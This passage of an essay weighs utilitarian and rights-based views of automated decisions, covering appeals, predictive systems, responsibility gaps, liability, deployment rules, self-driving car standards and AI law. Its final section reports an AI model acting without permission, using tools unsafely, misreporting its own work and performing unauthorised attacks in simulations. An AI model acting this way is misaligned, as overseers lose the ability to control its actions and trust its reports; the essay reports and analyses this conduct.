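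Appeals also help some people more than others. Huq expects money, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of their cases. He would rather fund testing of the whole system and correction of its data than appeals, and he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. Such tests would protect more people in the long run, including those who never appeal. But a test that finds an error rate of 5% doesn't show which claimants were wrongly refused, so by itself it wouldn't help someone like Taylor, who needed somewhere to live.

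Huq replies that a mistake isn't necessarily a wrong. Criminal courts convict some innocent people even when everyone follows the rules, and we accept this because no system is perfect. But courts also hear appeals, and accepting that some errors are unavoidable doesn't justify ignoring a person who can point one out.

None of this requires a human decision-maker. Another program could explain the refusal, and the system could accept the tenant's proof and recalculate her claim. So the argument for contestable reasons is separate from Susienka's argument for human judgment.

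### Deciding people's treatment by prediction

Some decisions are hard to contest because they rest on what a person may do in the future. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems in which an agency uses a rule produced by machine learning to predict an outcome for individuals and decide how to treat them. One example is COMPAS, the commercial tool that predicts reoffending. A program that looks for cancer on a scan is not an example, because it checks for a condition the patient may already have.

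AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future* argues that these systems share flaws that cancel out their supposed benefits and are hard to fix with better technology. It concludes that we should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. It also offers 27 questions, based on seven criticisms, that campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check one.

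There is good reason to put the burden of proof on developers. They usually know more about their system than the people it affects, and earlier cases show that predictions can look successful without helping the people they should. The program that predicted health care costs failed to identify many sick Black patients, and Wisconsin's dropout predictions seem to have done little for pupils, problems that more accurate predictions would not have solved.

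But this is mostly an argument about results. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents for the 2024 version, in which they say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms." A utilitarian can easily accept that criticism. Much of it would no longer apply to a system that predicted the right outcome, treated groups fairly and left people better off than the caseworkers it replaced did.

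The remaining complaint would be that people have a harder time disproving predictions about their future than claims about their past. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because it believes she missed payments, she can check her records and show that she didn't. If it refuses her because people with similar records often miss payments later, she has no comparable way to prove it wrong. She might have repaid the loan, but nobody will find out because she didn't get it.

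Huq considers a related objection, that the state should judge people as individuals rather than by statistics. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now. Her friend believes it is blue because he is looking at it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with her friend's eyesight, because his belief, unlike hers, depended on the screen's actual color.

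The difference matters for punishment. Suppose 90% of the claimants with a certain profile are cheating, and the office fines all of them $1,000. For someone who can't change her profile, the incentive to be honest is

fine × [P(fine if she cheats) − P(fine if she is honest)] = 1,000 × (1 − 1) = 0

The claimant pays the fine whether or not she cheats. If investigators instead look at what each claimant did, and catch 60% of cheats while wrongly fining 2% of honest people, a $1,000 fine gives each claimant an incentive of 1,000 × (0.60 − 0.02) = $580 to be honest.

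Huq thinks that this gives the state a reason to use individual evidence, but doubts that it gives the claimant grounds for complaint, because deterrence is the state's interest, not hers. That doubt seems wrong, because an honest claimant can complain that she was fined for something she didn't do, and that under this method she would have been fined no matter how she behaved.

He sees no similar problem with predictions for bail or parole, since governments already use statistics about the whole population to justify rules such as seatbelt laws. But jail is a far heavier burden than wearing a seatbelt, and it falls on only a few people, who haven't yet missed court. This is a strong objection to jailing people for what they might do. It applies just as much to a judge who relies on her experience of similar defendants, so it isn't an objection to AI in particular.

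### The responsibility gap

We normally blame someone for a harm only if she could have foreseen and prevented it. Systems that learn from data can make such a person hard to find. The developers didn't write the rule that led to the harm, the operator couldn't predict what the system would do, and blaming or punishing the software would be pointless. Matthias (2004) called this the responsibility gap.

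Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, and the commander may have ordered a lawful attack. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame either of them and that we can't meaningfully punish a machine. Since he also thinks somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

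Many apparent responsibility gaps disappear once we look at the decisions people made earlier. If a vendor hid poor test results, or a manager ignored complaints, we can blame them even though neither decided the individual case. A manager who chose a system she knew was wrong in 12% of cases is responsible for exposing claimants to that risk. A true gap remains only if everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable.

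Putting a person in charge of the final decision can make matters worse by directing blame at the wrong person. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such people may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a referee signs 36 drafts in three hours and misses a serious error, her signature makes her the easiest person to blame, though the officials who gave her five minutes for each draft may deserve it more.

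### Systems without duties

Eggert (2023) raises a different problem. She writes about driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which can injure or kill people who have a right not to be harmed. On the standard view, a right of this kind corresponds to somebody else's duty, and to violate the right is to breach the duty. An AI system has no moral duties. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian and none of the people behind the car breached a duty, it seems that nobody violated her rights. Yet she has a right not to be killed, and her death seems to be more than bad luck. Eggert discusses three ways out:

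- We could accept that it was bad luck, as if lightning had struck the pedestrian. Eggert finds this too dismissive, because harming someone who has a right not to be harmed should have consequences, such as a duty to compensate.
- We could follow the philosopher Judith Thomson and say that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would support compensation. But as Jeff McMahan objected, a falling boulder isn't subject to moral rules, so it is hard to see how it could break one.
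- We could program the system to behave as though it had duties. Eggert compares this to John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A car that always brakes for pedestrians follows the right rule, but it doesn't recognise that they have rights, can't reason about conflicts between those rights, and doesn't care whether it acts well.

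She finds none of the three satisfactory. The problem she raises is less serious for public agencies, because they have duties of their own. If the law entitles tenants to housing benefit, the benefits office owes it to them however it processes their claims. When its system wrongly refuses a tenant, the office breaches that duty, even if every employee was careful. The problem is harder when a careful company's self-driving car kills a stranger, because the company owed the stranger only reasonable care.

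Eggert then asks what we should do if a system reduces harm but makes it harder to do justice to the victims. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year, and in 80 of these cases the victim's family can hold a driver responsible. Driverless cars would kill 20 people, and nobody would be at fault. Let *a* be the value of holding someone responsible for a death, where 1 is the value of preventing a death. Human drivers are then better only if

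100 − 80a < 20, so a > 1

In other words, holding someone responsible would have to matter more than saving a life. Eggert also thinks it would be perverse to prefer more deaths just to have someone to blame. We care about doing justice to victims because we care about their rights, so preventing the harm must come first.

But Eggert thinks accountability has some value of its own, and it could decide a closer case. If driverless cars killed 95 people instead of 20, human drivers would be better whenever *a* is above 5/80, or about 0.06. She doesn't say how much weight accountability should have, and expects the weight to vary from case to case.

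### Compensation without blame

Victims can receive compensation even when no one is to blame. Under strict liability, whoever operates a system pays for the harm it causes, even if she did nothing wrong. Insurance spreads the cost. Eggert similarly argues that someone may have to compensate a victim because she caused the harm, benefited from the system, or agreed in advance to take responsibility for it.

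Suppose a hospital's AI system treats 10,000 patients a year and seriously injures five of them in ways nobody could have foreseen. If each receives $400,000, the total is $2 million, or $200 per patient treated. The hospital can buy insurance for somewhat more than that, and the injured patients don't have to prove anyone was careless.

Strict liability also gives the hospital a reason to make the system safer. Suppose better monitoring would cost $50 per patient and reduce the injuries from five to three, saving $80 per patient in compensation. The hospital would gain by paying for it. If victims had to prove carelessness and usually failed, the hospital would save almost nothing and might not add the monitoring.

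This is a good answer to the worry that victims will be left with nothing, but money can't do everything that accountability does. A family may want someone to explain what happened, admit that it was wrong and apologise. An insurer can pay them without doing any of this. If someone acted recklessly, a payment from the hospital's insurer doesn't punish her either.

Liability can also lead organizations to treat injuries as an expense. If the monitoring cost $100 per patient instead of $50, the hospital would save money by letting two more patients a year be harmed and compensating them. A utilitarian may accept this if the payments reflect the full harm and the hospital uses the savings well. Many people would say that paying compensation doesn't give the hospital the right to injure its patients.

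Finally, people can claim compensation only if they know that a system harmed them. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but a tenant whom a system wrongly refuses may believe she didn't qualify. Without an explanation, she has no reason to make a claim.

### Counting respect as an outcome

Utilitarians can reply to all these objections by counting respect and accountability among the outcomes. People feel humiliated when nobody listens to them, and they lose trust in agencies that won't explain their decisions. These are effects on welfare, so a utilitarian evaluation should already include them.

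The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that some algorithms are wrong because they undermine people's autonomy, meaning their capacity to govern themselves. One example is TVAAS, a program that scored teachers by their students' test results. It had no test results for physical education or art, so it scored those teachers by how students at their school did in other subjects. When these results fell, one excellent teacher lost a bonus and another missed out on tenure. In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Hill replies that consequentialists can condemn the program for the same reasons, because basing important decisions about teachers on unreliable scores leads to bad results.

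Hill is right about this case, but the agreement depends on the facts. Suppose the scores had encouraged teachers to help each other, and students had learned much more as a result. The consequences might then be good overall, in which case a consequentialist would approve of the program. The art teacher would still have the same complaint, that she lost tenure because of lessons she didn't teach.

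Utilitarians can account for respect by counting it as an outcome when evidence can show how much welfare people lose without it. If doctors get 8% of treatment decisions wrong, an AI system gets 5% wrong, and a wrong decision reduces a patient's welfare by 40 units, the system's greater accuracy adds an average of 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 units per patient. The doctors are still better if patients lose an average of 2 units because no person decided their case, but the system is better if they lose only 0.5.

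The hospital could ask patients how much more risk of a wrong decision they would accept to have a doctor decide. Someone who would accept one extra percentage point values the doctor's involvement at 0.4 units, and someone who would accept five points values it at 2 units. The hospital could also check whether patients trust its decisions less or avoid treatment after it introduces the system. The result could favour either side, and nobody would have chosen the numbers to get the answer they wanted.

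Now suppose the patient never finds out that software made the decision, because a doctor presents it as his own. She isn't upset and doesn't trust the hospital any less. Susienka would say the patient still hasn't received the respect she deserves. A utilitarian who thinks welfare is pleasure has to say she has lost nothing, though the lie may do harm if it comes out.

A utilitarian with a broader view of welfare could say that being respected is part of a good life, even for someone who doesn't notice its absence. This lets him agree with Susienka, but he then needs a way to decide how large the loss is. If he sets it at 1.3 units because the system's accuracy is worth 1.2, and raises it to 3.1 when a better system is worth 3, he has already accepted the objection and is choosing numbers to match it.

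Assigning a value to respect can change what the objection means, even if the value is well supported. Suppose a hospital could let software decide the cases of 20 patients, which would give its doctors time to attend properly to 100 others whom they would otherwise rush. If the aim is simply to maximize respect, the hospital should do this. One of the 20 could answer that her doctor owed her his attention, and that giving it to five other people doesn't fulfill that obligation. Her complaint works like a right that limits the pursuit of the best total, and counting respect as part of the total removes that limit.

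The utilitarian has a fair response when doctors are scarce. If the hospital can't give everyone proper attention, it will fail some patients whatever it does, and it is hard to see why it should fail 100 instead of 20. The response is much weaker if the hospital has enough doctors and uses the software only to save money.

Accountability raises the same issue. An investigation after a death can prevent the next one, and seeing someone take responsibility can comfort the family. A utilitarian can count both effects. But blaming the referee who had five minutes for each draft might comfort the family just as much, as long as they didn't know how little time she had. A utilitarian can object that scapegoating hides the real cause of the error and that people lose trust in an agency when they discover it. Those are good reasons in most cases, though they depend on what people find out. The referee's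 own objection, that she wasn't to blame, would be true even if nobody discovered it.

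## From an estimate of benefit to permission to deploy

An evaluation estimates how much better or worse off people would be if an agency used a system, and somebody then has to decide whether to use it. Suppose the benefit office tests a new system on 5,000 claims, tossing a coin to assign each one to the system or a caseworker. The system adds an estimated 30 units of welfare per 1,000 claims, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to +70, so it probably helps people but might harm them.

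The benefit is also uneven. The system wrongly refuses 7% of the disabled claimants who qualify, while caseworkers wrongly refuse 4%. With 100 such claimants in every 1,000 claims, that means three more wrongful refusals. If caseworkers check every refusal before it takes effect, the rate returns to 4%, but the checks cause delays and the estimated benefit falls from 30 to 18.

### Four rules, four decisions

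The office could use any of four rules to decide, and each leads to a different decision:

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Deploy if the expected benefit is positive | Use the system for every claim |
| Deploy if the lower confidence limit is positive | Keep the caseworkers |
| Deploy in stages and keep measuring | Use the system for half the claims in one district, then decide again |
| Maximise benefit among systems that meet fixed constraints | Use the system, but have caseworkers check refusals |

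The last decision assumes a constraint that no group's rate of wrongful refusals may rise.

Utilitarians have a strong argument for deciding by expected benefit. If the office has no other evidence and the error in its estimate follows a bell curve, the chance that the system does harm is about 7%. A perfect study would change the decision only if the system does harm, and would raise the expected benefit from 30 to about 30.6 units per 1,000 claims. If the office decides 200,000 claims a year, a year's delay loses 6,000 units and the study adds about 130 a year, so it would take nearly fifty years to make up for the delay.

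Insisting on a positive lower limit also favours whatever the office already does. If the office used the system today and were considering a return to caseworkers, the interval for that change would run from −70 to +10. The lower limit would again be negative, so the office would keep the system on the same evidence that now leads it to keep the caseworkers.

The lower limit is more useful when the office can't take an estimate at face value. Suppose twenty vendors offer systems that make no difference to anyone, and the office tests each on 5,000 claims. By luck alone, the best of them will appear to add about 38 units per 1,000 claims. About half of the twenty will have a positive estimate, but each has only a 2.5% chance of a positive lower limit. Even so, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will pass. Requiring a positive lower limit also gives vendors a reason to pay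 for a large trial.

Deploying in stages lets the office learn while some claimants already benefit. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so if the estimate stays at 30, the interval will exclude zero after

5,000 × (40 / 30)² ≈ 8,900 claims

The office therefore needs about 3,900 more. It should fix its stopping rule in advance, because repeated checks produce false alarms. If the system made no difference and the office tested at each of ten evenly spaced stages, using the usual 5% threshold, it would still find a difference at some stage about 19% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

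A stage is informative only if it resembles full deployment. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) describes the taxis that Uber and the AI company Wayve have run in London since 3 September 2026. A licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel and can intervene, which protects passengers but means the crash rate measures the car and the driver together. To learn about the car alone, the companies have to work out what would have happened without each intervention.

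The constraint lowers expected benefit by 12 units per 1,000 claims and prevents three wrongful refusals. The original estimates already include the harm of those refusals, so the office is acting as if each one were at least 4 units worse than it had assumed. A utilitarian might accept the constraint if she suspected that the estimates understated the harm to disabled claimants. Someone who thinks these claimants have a right to equal treatment would want the constraint even if the estimates were perfect.

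### Rare and irreversible harms

The expected-benefit rule works badly when the result depends on the probability of a disaster that nobody has observed. Suppose a fault in the system could stop everyone's payments for two months, at a cost of 2 million units. In ordinary use the system adds 6,000 units a year, so it is worth using only if the yearly chance of the fault is below

6,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.3%

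One engineer thinks the fault would happen once in 1,000 years, which makes the expected benefit +4,000 units a year. Another thinks it would happen once in 100 years, which makes the expected benefit −14,000. No trial could settle their disagreement. Even ten years without a failure would be consistent with a yearly chance of failure of up to 26%. The same problem limits staged deployment, because a small stage will almost certainly end before the fault appears.

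The office can make the fault less harmful instead of estimating its probability more precisely. If a backup could restore payments within three days, the harm might fall to 100,000 units. The system would then be worth using if the yearly chance of the fault was below 6%, and both engineers could agree to that.

Irreversible decisions create another difficulty, because an agency that makes one can't use what it learns later. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of adding 10 units a year and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm a year. Its expected benefit is 9 − 5 = 4 units a year. After a year, either of use or of careful study, the agency will know which kind of system it has. Over ten years, its options are worth:

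- Deploy now, with no way back: 10 × 4 = 40
- Study for a year, then deploy only if the system is good: 9 × 9 = 81
- Deploy now, and stop after a year if the system is bad: 4 + 9 × 9 = 85

Deploying a system as soon as its expected benefit is positive is right if the agency can later stop using it, but a serious mistake if it can't. An agency that has closed its offices and dismissed its caseworkers may be less able to stop than it realises.

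A utilitarian can reply that the agency applied the rule to too few options. If it had compared deploying now with studying first, and not just with never deploying, studying first would have had the higher expected benefit. This reply is correct, but the agency would then have to estimate what it could learn by waiting, as well as what the system does. The reply also doesn't help with the payment fault, because another year of study would reveal very little about it.

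### Slightly safer cars now or nearly perfect cars later

The most detailed attempt to calculate the harm caused by waiting concerns self-driving cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, estimates American road deaths over several decades under three policies, in which regulators let people buy the cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

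A simplified version of the calculation for one year is

lives saved = D × s × g

Suppose there would be 40,000 road deaths a year without self-driving cars. Self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 5% of the miles would save only 200 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 28,800. Nearly all of the benefit comes long after the first cars go on sale, so the argument for an early release depends on how much it speeds up the later improvement.

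RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 futures that the researchers examined:

| | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than the average driver | Almost perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% better by 2035 | Almost perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
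| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though people buy the better cars more quickly. The researchers assumed that cars improve with experience on many kinds of road, so a large fleet improves faster than a few test vehicles.

In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of the futures. In the long term, it saved more in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). *The Enemy of Good*, however, allows that long-term deaths could be comparable if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, though Kalra and Groves thought this implausible.

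The agreement across those 500 futures is weaker evidence than it would be if the futures came from different models, because they all came from the same one. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user, not the model, supplies the assumptions about how fast self-driving cars will spread and improve. The user also enters the growth in travel, improvements in ordinary cars and whether owners can upgrade the cars they have, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the research.

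The assumption about learning now looks doubtful for at least one company, Waymo. Its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would be expected to have, after covering less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. They drove on mapped city streets, so other roads may still require much more experience. But if a small fleet can become this safe within a few years, far fewer people would die because regulators insisted on a high standard than if reaching it took until 2040.

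### What passengers will accept

Releasing self-driving cars early, as in Kalra and Groves, saves lives only if people use them. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. They asked roughly half of the participants how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the rest the same question about a human driver. In the first study, only 11% of those asked about a self-driving car would accept one that was 10% safer than the average driver.

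One reason is that most people think they drive unusually well. Half of the 1,745 people in the first study believed that at least 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated themselves more highly also wanted the cars to be safer. The scale didn't let people rate themselves as worse than average, so the researchers asked 896 more people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%.

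People also demanded more from a machine than from another person. In the third study, participants on average wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79%. The researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. This half rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the other half did and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars were about the same. Correcting people's opinion of themselves may therefore do little to make self-driving cars more acceptable.

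Shariff and colleagues think that promises of safety can backfire, because people react badly when something that should protect them causes harm. They cite an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) about two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, and the other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first, although it was almost twice as likely to leave them unprotected.

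Participants were answering questions about imaginary cars, as the researchers acknowledge, and may behave differently when a real car is cheap and convenient. The third study also used paid online workers instead of a representative sample. Some people do ride in Waymo's driverless cars, but those cars have a much better safety record than 10% above average, so their passengers don't contradict the 11% figure.

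For a utilitarian, refusal matters because of its effects, whether or not it is reasonable. A passenger who turns down a safer car stays exposed to human driving, and so do the people around her. A fatal crash could also lead the public or the government to reject the cars for years. Suppose such a backlash would reduce the lives saved by an early release from RAND's 1.1 million to 300,000, and that waiting until the cars were nearly perfect would avoid it and save the full 580,000. If q is the probability of a backlash, the early release saves more lives on average when

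1,100,000 × (1 − q) + 300,000 × q > 580,000, so q < 65%

Kalra made the same point without giving a number. She told RAND that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life over time, and that the right standard is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

A regulator may also be able to increase the benefit of an early release by choosing who uses the cars first. Shariff and colleagues suggest starting with the minority who admit to being poor drivers. If a woman who crashes at twice the average rate switches to a car that is 10% safer than average, her crash rate falls from 2 to 0.9 times the average. Her switch prevents eleven times as many crashes per mile as an average driver's, which lowers the rate only from 1 to 0.9. But people judge their own driving poorly, so the worst drivers may not volunteer.

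Treating refusal as just another disadvantage has limits, because pedestrians can't refuse to share the road with a car the way passengers can refuse to ride in it. A regulator that sets a standard only by asking what customers will buy leaves out people who face the risk without being customers.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a standard above the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

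The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but the British standard of a careful and competent driver excludes them. Suppose average drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, careful and competent drivers have 6, and a self-driving car has 8, so the car fails the standard. Keeping it off the road leads to 20 more serious crashes if it would have replaced a billion miles of average driving, but prevents 20 if it would have replaced the same distance driven by careful taxi drivers. So even a regulator who cares only about the number of crashes can sensibly require cars to be safer than the average driver if she doesn't know whose driving they will replace.

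The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles, proposes to set the standard at that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some of those the department had consulted earlier called this unambitious. The department answers that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher one would delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. This is essentially Kalra and Groves' argument, applied to a higher starting point.

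The draft contains no numerical target, such as 50% fewer collisions. The department expects that, for the next few years, there will be too few self-driving cars on British roads to produce statistically reliable results. Collision figures are also available only after the government has permitted the cars and they are in use. Inspectors would instead assess how a car behaves, such as how it controls its speed, anticipates hazards, follows traffic law and treats cyclists.

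The department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. But a car could pass every test of ordinary driving and still make a mistake no person would make, such as misreading an unusual object in the road. The Act therefore also requires the government to assess the vehicles' performance every year and publish its conclusions. This in effect adds the staged rule to a test of behaviour, and the assessments will be the first good check on whether the right behaviour leads to fewer injuries.

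One draft principle adds a constraint on how the total safety benefit is distributed. Self-driving cars should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users." The department also states a stricter aim, that the overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group. A car that prevented 100 injuries to passengers but caused five additional injuries to cyclists would fail the stricter version. Whether it failed the draft principle would depend on what counts as disproportionate.

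None of this is final, because Parliament must approve the final text, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by techUK, a technology industry body that supports the proposed standard. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The government aims to have the whole framework working in 2027.

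### Laws about who decides

Laws on decisions about individuals mostly regulate how an organisation reaches a decision, not whether people end up better off. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

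This right doesn't depend on the system's accuracy, so Article 22 would still apply if the benefit office's system made half as many mistakes as its caseworkers. The right also doesn't guarantee a good decision, because a caseworker who reviews the refusal may be wrong. A utilitarian could defend the article as protection against errors that don't show up in averages, while others would defend it because they think the claimant is owed a person's attention.

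The EU AI Act addresses the same problem through design requirements. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used to decide on jobs, credit and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

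Oversight of this kind improves outcomes only if people override the right decisions. Some judges who could override a risk program did better than the program, but others did worse, so an organisation can't assume that letting people override a system will make its decisions more accurate. This power can still be very valuable in an emergency, because someone who can stop the system after a hundred wrong refusals can prevent the next ten thousand, even if she is no better than the system at deciding a single claim.

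Colorado has moved away from judging outcomes. Its 2024 AI Act would have made organisations responsible for preventing algorithmic discrimination, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the Act's replacement, SB 26-189, drops this duty. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new approach as one of transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Organisations must also make disclosures about adverse outcomes, which include any decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

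A lender that makes the required disclosures to applicants and meets its other duties could therefore comply with the new law while using a system that leaves those applicants worse off. Disclosure can still improve outcomes indirectly. An applicant who learns why she was refused can correct a mistake, and records can reveal that one group gets more wrongful refusals than another, but only if someone checks them for the pattern.

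The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if Colorado's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay it. California's narrower rules are due to take effect on the same day.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

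AI companies also release general-purpose models in stages and under constraints, mostly following rules they write themselves. OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can still release a model at this level, but it must strengthen its safeguards first. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities.

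These stages reduce the risk of misuse, but they don't show how likely misuse is. Trusted testers are the people least likely to attack a hospital, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the same access.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done.

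It had also become more useful in that it was less likely to give up on a difficult task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". The two changes are related, because an agent that keeps going past obstacles will sometimes keep going past one that is there for a good reason. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work.

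This looks like a constraint, since better performance on tasks didn't make up for the failure. But Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which suggests that OpenAI may have weighed the benefits when it set the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the reports don't give the threshold or the model's scores.

Whether a model passes also depends heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its scope in the test OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software. A company that relied on only one of these tests could reach the wrong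 conclusion about whether the model meets its constraint.

Even so, the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easy to defend by its expected consequences. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the added benefit of the new model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so much of that benefit might only be delayed. A regulator needs a much stronger reason to keep a safer self-driving car off the road, because the alternative is human drivers, who killed more than 37,000 Americans in 2016.
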